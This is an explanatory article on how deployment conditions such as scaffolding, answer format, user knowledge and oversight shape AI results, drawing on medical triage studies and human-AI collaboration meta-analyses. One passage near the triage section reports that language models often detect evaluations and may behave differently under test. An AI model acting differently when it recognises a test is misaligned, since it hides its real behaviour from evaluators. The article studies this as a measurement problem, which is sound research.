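# How deployment conditions change what an AI system achieves: task, users, stakes, oversight, accountability and access

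## What deployment conditions are and how they affect results

Deployment conditions are the features of an AI system's use, other than the model itself, that can change what the system achieves or how people judge it. Examples include the user's knowledge and the presence of a reviewer. Their effect can be large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical cases to three language models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant illness 94.9% of the time. Members of the British public who used the same models on the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models date from 2024 and stronger ones have since replaced them, but a lack of medical knowledge in the models cannot explain the gap, because both tests used the same models.

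### Model, product and deployment

In ordinary speech, "ChatGPT" can mean a model, a product or a deployment. A model is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. A product combines the model with other software, such as standing instructions that the user never sees, a memory of earlier conversations, web search and safety filters. A deployment is a model put to use in a particular product, for particular users, under particular rules.

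In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context (users, type of task, oversight). They illustrate this with one clinical model in two deployments. In the first, a question about a drug interaction goes straight to the model, and its first reply is returned. In the second, added instructions make the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Because both deployments use the same model, testing M alone would not reveal this difference.

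The formula does not specify how S and C combine with M, but an experiment by the same researchers suggests that they do not simply add up. Across 180 transcripts from three models, a set of instructions meant to help users check the answers raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but did not change another's. An effect measured in one model may therefore not appear in another.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured the effect of the product layer in a service that people use. They put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, three times each, through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface that gives developers and researchers access to a model without the consumer product around it. GPT-5.3's replies averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the API, and 98% of the website replies invited the user to continue,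 compared with 71% of the API replies. With GPT-5.4, such invitations were more common through the API, appearing in 99% of replies compared with 67% on the website.

The product changed the medical content of the answers much less than their manner, at least in fresh sessions with no memory or connected health records. For GPT-5.3, the overlap in clinical concepts between two replies to the same question was 0.615 across routes and 0.653 within a route, where 1 means identical lists. Pu and colleagues expect memory and connected records to widen the gap. Most evaluations of medical chatbots use the API, which patients seldom use. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues more broadly that prevailing tests concentrate on model capability and largely overlook how people adapt to a tool, misuse it or rely on it too heavily.

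### From question to consequence

In one case from the British trial, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The headache could be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which needs emergency care. Suppose he asks a chatbot about it.

The student starts by describing the problem, and what he types depends on what he knows. A person without medical training may leave out the vital detail, that the problem came on suddenly. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message held only part of the necessary information. The form of the task also matters, because an open chat leaves the student to choose which facts to include, while a questionnaire would ask for them.

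The product then adds its own material, which depends partly on the user's access tier. An access tier is the version of a product (free, paid, professional or restricted) that a user can reach. When Pu and colleagues collected their main data in April 2026, every ChatGPT account holder had GPT-5.3 but GPT-5.4 required a subscription, so two students with the same headache could have been using different models.

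Small differences in the user's wording can then change the model's answer. In the British trial, two people described this same emergency in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The student now has to decide what the reply means for him. His knowledge affects this step too, and so do the stakes, which are what the person deciding gains or loses by being right or wrong. The trial's participants were paid £2.25 to play a part. A person with a real headache has far more reason to read carefully, though whether people do so needs to be tested.

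Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop what the system does. A hospital can provide it, but at home there is usually no reviewer. Reviewers override the system when they depart from its recommendation. In some deployments, the model checks the human's decision instead.

The student then goes to bed or calls an ambulance, and the wrong choice can harm him or other people. If he calls an ambulance he doesn't need, its crew is unavailable to other patients for an hour, but if he needs one and spends the night in a dark room instead, he could die. This difference in harm determines which mistakes a deployment can tolerate, and how many, even though it doesn't change the model's answer.

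Accountability determines who answers for the outcome, to whom, and with what penalty. It comes last in time, but it can influence every earlier step because people anticipate it.

A failure at any of these points can undo good work at the others. In the British trial, the models mentioned a relevant illness in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations. They did much better when tested alone, and users named a relevant illness much less often in their final answers, so information was lost both before and after the model replied.

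### Changed results and changed judgments

A deployment condition can change what happens or how people judge it afterward. Discussions of AI in medicine and law often mix the two.

Deployment conditions changed the answers people wrote down in the headache trial, and they can also change how people judge the same outcome. In an experiment in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The AI was an image reader, not a language model. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist looked once before seeing the flag and once after. The miss and the injury were the same in both versions. Nearly 75% of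 jurors found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

The difference between 53% and 75% is about 22 percentage points. In relative terms, 75% is about 41% higher than 53%, which the university's announcement described as "almost 50% more likely". Relative figures nearly always sound larger, so readers need the two original percentages to judge the size of the difference.

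The experiment holds the miss constant by design, so it cannot show whether a second look catches more bleeds. A hospital that adopted double reading because of this result would have evidence about lawsuits but not about patient outcomes. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when the researchers also told participants how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, even though the care was the same.

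Judgments can still affect results. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown and a co-author of the 2026 experiment, argues in Penn State's announcement that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. If he is right, a verdict in one case changes the care in later cases, and those patients go through follow-up tests and anxiety as a result.

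### Reliance and its failures

Deployment conditions have much of their effect by changing whether people follow an AI system's advice. Reliance means acting on that advice, whether or not it is right. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

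Over-reliance means following wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a trial in Kenyan clinics. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts that a language model had raised about clinicians' decisions, and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%.

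Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. One participant in the headache trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", a reason based on the reply's tone rather than its content. The bias is one cause of over-reliance, but it does no visible damage when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well merely by complying.

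Agreement is also a poor measure because the person may already have held the same view. Most of the experiments in their review therefore record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers can then count justified and unjustified switches separately, as the ratios called relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do.

### Language models and risk-scoring algorithms

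Much of the older evidence concerns risk-scoring algorithms. These programs take a fixed list of facts, such as a defendant's age and previous arrests, and return a number or label, such as the estimated chance of another arrest. The user has little control over the input, and the same input normally gives the same score. Most deployment conditions therefore take effect after the output, when a judge reads the score and decides whether to override it, but they still matter. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which covers prediction-based decision systems, attributes many differences in effectiveness to context, from the individual user's decision to the surrounding institution.

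With a language model, deployment conditions also matter before the model produces an output, because the user writes the question. The answer to the same question also varies from run to run. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise testers to repeat each case and keep the model version fixed. When Pu and colleagues repeatedly put the same question to GPT-5.4 by the same route, any two replies shared only about 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited.

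Reliance is harder to define for a language model than for a risk score, which a person either follows or does not. A language model's output may include arguments for both options, or a correct diagnosis and the wrong treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. There is no agreed answer, so rates of over-reliance measured with risk scores do not apply directly to chatbots.

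### Comparing two deployments

Comparing results before and after a condition changes may not isolate its effect, because deployments rarely change one thing at a time. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions, and showed a red alert for serious problems. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alert but could leave their decision unchanged. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

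At the start, 35% to 40% of visits handled by clinicians who had the tool ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure later fell to 20%. In the meantime, Penda had begun coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, made the software faster, and adjusted the alert thresholds. The clinicians had also gained weeks of practice. The before-and-after figures cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

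Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. For the others, the model ran in the background and logged alerts that nobody saw, and their rate stayed at 40%. A change in the season or the mix of patients would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the fall among clinicians with the tool. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the tool, faster software and coaching. To separate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to assign coaching at random too.

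Korom and colleagues do offer indirect evidence for it. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the opening month (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% lower in the main period (6.8% to 18.3%). If researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals calculated like this would contain the true value. The two intervals overlap, so the evidence that the effect grew is suggestive at best.

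Agweyu and colleagues later tested the tool in a larger set of Penda's clinics, with 9,347 patients in the analysis. They randomised 103 clinicians, rather than the patients, because a clinician could not realistically set aside what the tool had taught when working without it. Experts more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the tool group's notes as appropriate. Treatment failure within 14 days, the most direct measure of the effect on patients, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other.

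Those raw rates are slightly worse for the tool group, but one clinic supplied 23% of that group's patients and only 8.6% of the comparison group's. Random assignment balances groups on average, but it can still leave gaps like this by chance. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool group's odds of failure were 0.77 times those of the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial neither establishes a benefit to patients nor rules one out, whereas a study that assessed only the notes would have reported a clear success.

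## How the form of the task changes a model's answers

The form of a task includes the wording of the question, the facts it provides, the answers it allows and whether the model may ask questions. Changing any of these can change the model's answer itself, apart from any misreading by the user. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, had alarming results in a test of triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In 2026, two research groups disagreed over the test, including how much of the result came from the form of the test.

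### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, starting two days after its launch on 7 January 2026. The researchers wrote two versions of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They submitted each of the 60 resulting vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients, 16 times. Across these submissions, they varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. They collected 960 responses.

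Every prompt ended with the same instructions. ChatGPT Health had to explain its view in at most 150 words, state its confidence as a percentage and choose one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. It had to rely only on the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

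Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had a single correct letter, and on these ChatGPT Health was right in 35.2% of A cases, 93.0% of B cases, 76.9% of C cases and 48.4% of D cases. It tended to send people with minor problems to a doctor and to under-triage emergencies (advise less urgent care than they required). The study's abstract gives the 35% and 48% after mentioning "dangerous failures", so readers can easily mistake them for the error rates, which were 64.8% and 51.6%.

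The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling the six illnesses would give an under-triage rate of 17%, and the rate would change again with a different selection of illnesses. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer separate tests.

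*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It also mentioned that the tool performed well on textbook emergencies.

### The asthma test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the triage failure came from the exam-like prompt. They published a first version in March and a heavily revised one in October, in which they withdrew part of the first.

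The March experiment tested five models on 17 medical scenarios through the API. It collected 1,275 responses under exam rules like those of the original study and 850 responses to patient-style messages without those rules. Where the two sets used the same patient wording, accuracy was 63.6% under exam rules and 70.1% without them. If the rules made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 1.5% of such experiments.

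That comparison removed both the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the answer format, so it could not show which of them mattered. The researchers therefore changed one instruction at a time in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter, it was right in 5 of 10 attempts. It was still right in 5 of 10 when they told it to use only the message, when they banned clarifying questions, and when they capped the explanation at 150 words. When they let it answer in free text, it was right in all 10.

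They then ran the asthma case 25 times in each format. The patient stayed the same, and the first two columns below differ only in the required form of the answer. The third column restores the full set of exam rules. Each cell shows how many responses recommended emergency care, the correct answer.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | All exam rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
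| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models always recommended the emergency room for this patient when they answered in their own words, so their failures when they answered with a letter do not show that they lacked the medical knowledge. The effect also depends on the model, since the two Claude models were right in both formats.

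The experiment had serious limits as a reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and some phrases may have hinted at the answer. Language models also scored the free-text answers, while the researchers read the letter answers directly. None of the tests used ChatGPT Health itself.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also submitted the original prompts, word for word, to two of the models, using all 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. GPT-5.2, which had nearly always failed the forced-letter asthma test, now recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6, which had always passed that test, recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 asthma responses and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis responses. The effect of forcing a letter answer evidently depends on the details of the case as well as the model.

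### Objections before and after publication

OpenAI also objected to the study. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but one of the journal's reviewers had made much the same point before publication. The reviewer found the prompts unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the model answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels.

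Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the letters to make the scoring reproducible and leave less room for interpretation afterwards. They acknowledged that they had tested no other wording, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound on those in real use, because real questions are often less complete and well organised than the vignettes.

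The lower-bound argument is plausible for the facts a patient leaves out. But a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for those facts, and the study's instructions prevented it from getting them. The net effect could raise or lower accuracy.

### The October replication

For the October version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, this time varying the wording and the answer format separately. A physician checked the patient-style rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them. The last column of the table below covers the four vignettes that the original 51.6% came from.

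| Wording of the case | Required answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The March result had reversed. Patient-style messages with free-text answers, the combination closest to ordinary use, now gave the lowest accuracy, and the same messages gave the highest when the model had to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage. The March title had attributed triage failure to evaluation format, "not model capability", which they changed to "not only model capability" in the October title.

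The 50% nearly matches the original headline figure, but every answer that counted as under-triage was a C, and none was lower. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no laboratory results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The language models that scored the answers had instructions to grade the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often graded this advice as C. When the models being tested had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

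The safety of that free-text advice depends on what the patient does with it. Someone with ketoacidosis who checks will probably find high readings and go to the emergency department, but someone who remembers only "be seen today" may book an appointment for the afternoon. A letter cannot express advice that depends on a reading, and a score based on the main recommendation ignores that dependence. Ramaswamy and colleagues had worried about interpreting free text after the fact, and the October results suggest that they were right, though their own solution creates a different distortion.

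The second disagreement is about which answer was correct. In the asthma vignette with objective data, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, had a blood oxygen level of 93–94% and could blow out air at about 60% of their usual best rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues read these signs, together with slightly raised carbon dioxide, as impending respiratory failure. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. The original standard came from three physicians who worked from published guidelines and agreed with one another almost perfectly. One physician's dissent does not overturn that standard, but 28 of the 33 original errors count as errors only if the standard is correct.

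### Why the format matters

A forced choice makes a model turn a graded judgment into one of a few categories. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined this step inside three small models with public weights, again using the 60 vignettes. Answering with a letter lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, from 71.7% to 55.0%, but raised the accuracy of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%.

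The smallest model kept making one mistake: it advised seeing a doctor in a few weeks when the right answer was 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text level. Part of the measured failure therefore came from how the letters were assigned to the options. Under shuffling, the model followed the content of the options far more than their position, so it was not simply favouring the letter B.

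To find out where the difference arose, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly in both formats while the models read the case. The format could not have had any effect at that stage, because the models process text from left to right and the answer instructions came after the case. Just before the answer, the emergency signal was weaker in both formats, so this weakening alone cannot explain the gap between them.

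The clearest difference was in which features were active just before the model chose a letter. In both Gemma models, features tied to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured influence on the letters, and the medical features the researchers had identified accounted for none. This suggests that the format has its effect when the model selects an answer, but does not prove it, because altering some of the format-related features in the smallest model changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

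This sensitivity also appears outside medicine. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues concluded that large language models are "not robust multiple choice selectors", and Sclar and colleagues documented sensitivity to superficial features of prompt design. A legal or financial test with lettered answers needs the same checks as a medical one.

The original prompt let the model express doubt only through a confidence percentage, which carried little information. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and confidence did not predict accuracy once the researchers accounted for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for a system prompt that required one of four triage levels and a confidence rating. The chatbots gave high confidence in 95.6% of ratings,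 including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

Banning follow-up questions removes another way for a model to handle doubt. In October, about 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient at least one direct question, and 60% made urgent care conditional on information the model did not have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these by keyword, so the figures are approximate. The ban made no difference to GPT-5.2 in the March test, but nobody would have answered its questions in that test. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, notes that a single static message cannot show whether a system changes its advice as a patient reveals more.

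The facts in the message matter as much as the rules for answering. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding objective data raised accuracy on the single-answer vignettes from 54.6% to 77.9%. The tool recommended too much care in 95.3% of the mildest cases without such data and in 34.4% with it. A person at home usually has no laboratory results to type in. But the extra data did not help with ketoacidosis, where all five of the tool's errors came in the version with laboratory results.

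A model's answer can also shift when a friend or relative plays down the patient's symptoms. In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 3.3% of responses without such a remark and 13.3% with one. A slim majority of the shifts, 21 of 40, were toward less urgent care. Claude Opus 4.6 reacted much more strongly in one vignette, about a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis. It recommended the emergency room in 8 of 8 responses without the remark and 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room every time in both conditions.

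Extra facts also affected a safety feature in ChatGPT Health, a banner that gives the number of a suicide and crisis line. For one patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. For another patient, it appeared in 7 of 16 responses without the results and in all 16 with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the banner appeared more often when patients described no method (25 of 128 responses) than when they described one (16 of 96). But one scenario accounted for 23 of the 25 banners, and another accounted for all 16. The evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it generally appeared more often when patients described no method.

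System instructions can change a model's answers even when the patient's message stays the same. Fraile Navarro and colleagues placed a long instruction before the patient-style messages, telling the model to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. In one run per case, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, up from about 74% in plain free text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. The instruction also required the model to choose one of four fixed recommendations. Some of the gain may have come from these fixed categories, which had already helped most of the models without any advice on reasoning.

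A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often detect evaluations. Lettered options, a word limit and a ban on questions are strong clues, since few patients would include them in a message. The triage experiments cannot isolate this cause, because removing the letters changes both the required answer format and the resemblance to an exam. The results also don't fit a constant effect of recognition well, because exam-like formats lowered accuracy in March and raised it in October. An experiment that isolates the effect would keep the answer format fixed and vary only the signs that the patient is fictional.

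### What a triage score says about use

A triage score describes how a system answered particular cases under particular rules, so its relevance depends on how closely those rules resemble the intended use. Forcing the model to answer with a letter looks artificial for a person chatting at home, but it would be realistic for a clinic whose software reads the letter and places the patient in a queue. For that clinic, GPT-5.2's forced-letter score of 4 out of 25 on the asthma case would be the relevant result, rather than its perfect free-text score. For the person at home, the free-text score would be more relevant, though that person also has to interpret the prose.

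The score is also specific to the system that produced it. The study log for ChatGPT Health recorded a version of GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, and the testers could not change the product's settings. The replies used other models through the API. Their results can show that format matters in models of this kind, but not that ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to the emergency room if it had been free to answer in its own words. Testing that would require giving the product the same cases in both formats.

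A score on chosen vignettes also doesn't measure the rate of harm among users. The 51.6% is a share of responses about two illnesses, and nobody has shown that the emergencies people bring to ChatGPT Health have a similar mix. *CARE-Bench* nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that a current consumer tool is poorly calibrated, without mentioning that it covers only two illnesses. Even a representative set of cases would leave out the user, and in the British headache trial the models' scores when working alone were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help.

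Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a repeatable test that would come closer to real use. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask its questions and grade only its final advice. They would also report results for both lettered and free-text answers, and how often the graders disagreed. Such a test would still use invented patients. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test for patient-facing systems is how they perform in real triage, and that human clinicians still do better there.

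## When a person and an AI together do better or worse than either alone

A person with an AI adviser can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Researchers call it human augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and human–AI synergy when the pair does better than either alone.

### Pairs compared with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many had several versions or measures, so the analysis covered 370 effect sizes. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

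Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets the researchers combine results measured in different units. They subtract the baseline's average score from the pair's, divide by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between participants) and correct slightly for small samples. Zero means the pair matched the baseline. By convention, values around 0.2 are small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would put the pair 2.3 points below the baseline.

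Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the pairs with the AI alone, and the average was slightly positive, at 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Pairs can match or beat each member on average and still lose to the better one, because the better member can differ from task to task. Suppose the AI scores 90% on one task, the person 60% and the pair 80%. On another task, the AI scores 50%, the person 80% and the pair 75%. The pair averages 77.5%, while the person and the AI each average 70%, yet the pair lost to the better member both times. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the analysis, blurs the distinction between the AI alone and the better member when it reports that the teams did not surpass AI systems working on their own.

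Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the pair did better than either member alone. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation between effect sizes was not due to sampling error. A g of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular deployment. Using the better member's score as the baseline also sets a slightly harsh standard, because luck partly determines which member looks better in a given experiment, and an organisation choosing between them in advance may not know which to pick.

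### The kind of task and the stronger partner

Most of the experiments used decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number. The 336 effect sizes from these tasks averaged −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). The other 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, and averaged 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference is statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks could be zero.

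Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. But in most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each produced a complete answer, and the person chose between them. MIT Sloan's press release lists summarising social media posts as one creative task in which collaboration often did best. But in one experiment in the data set, AI summaries of posts that people had edited were rated 5.5 out of 7, above the AI's unedited summaries (4.7) but below the summaries people wrote themselves (5.8).

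Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both, with an average g of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by an average g of 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). About two thirds of the effect sizes (249 of 370) came from cases where the AI was better.

In Cabrera and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which the meta-analysis includes, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another, although the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, explained the contrast to MIT Sloan by suggesting that people who are better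 at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI. The meta-analysis did not measure that judgment, so this remains a hypothesis.

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the person and the AI did separate parts of the task. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI then used to assess a patient. The therapists scored 75% alone, the AI 87% and the combination 93%. In another, the AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The third, the summary-editing experiment, shows that dividing the work does not guarantee a gain. The three experiments produced only four effect sizes, too few to establish an average.

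### Older systems and generative AI

The 2024 analysis mainly covers older systems, such as image classifiers and simple predictive models, because its search ended in June 2023. Losses were larger for simple statistical models (an average effect of −0.59) than for deep learning (−0.02), and the average effect rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. That trend might have suggested that better AI would eliminate the losses.

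People working with generative AI apparently still do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Pairs again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and among these the pairs did worse than the better member by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the gap to 0.20.

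AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. Extraction errors could have affected the estimate, though a second agent built on another company's model found no incorrect numbers in the 30 papers it checked. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to test older models. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

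Experiments in which the person and the AI divided the work showed more synergy in the 2026 data. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this result as something to test in future experiments.

### How the pair's accuracy depends on four kinds of case

A pair can fall short through over-reliance, under-reliance or both, and overall accuracy does not show which. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to separate the two in experiments where people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. They sort cases into four groups by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice, both or neither was correct.

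Two rates measure reliance, each using one of these cells. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person correctly switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person correctly kept their own answer when only they were right. Neither rate counts cases in which the person and the AI already agreed.

The pair's accuracy follows from the size of the cells and the two rates. If people keep a right answer that the AI shares, and never find the right answer when both were wrong, then:

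pair's accuracy = both right + (RAIR × only the AI right) + (RSR × only the person right)

Each cell here is a share of all cases. A person who always copied the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, so the formula would give the AI's accuracy. A person who always ignored it would have a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%, so the formula would give the person's accuracy when working alone.

For the pair to beat the AI alone, the right answers that people save by standing firm must outnumber the right answers they lose by refusing good advice:

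RSR × only the person right > (1 − RAIR) × only the AI right

For the pair to beat the person alone, the right answers gained by switching must outnumber those lost by switching:

RAIR × only the AI right > (1 − RSR) × only the person right

These conditions suggest another possible reason why pairs did well when the person was stronger. People who are generally reluctant to change their minds might have a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 90% on every task. Suppose the person is stronger on one task, where only the person is right in 20% of cases and only the AI in 10%. Compared with the person alone, the pair gains 5 points when the person switches to a correct answer and loses 2 when the person switches to a wrong one, so it beats its better member by 3 points. On another task, the AI is stronger and the two percentages are swapped. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains 9 points when the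 person keeps a correct answer and loses 10 when the person rejects good advice, so it falls 1 point short of the AI. A general preference for one's own answer could therefore produce the pattern in the meta-analysis, even if stronger people were no better at judging the AI.

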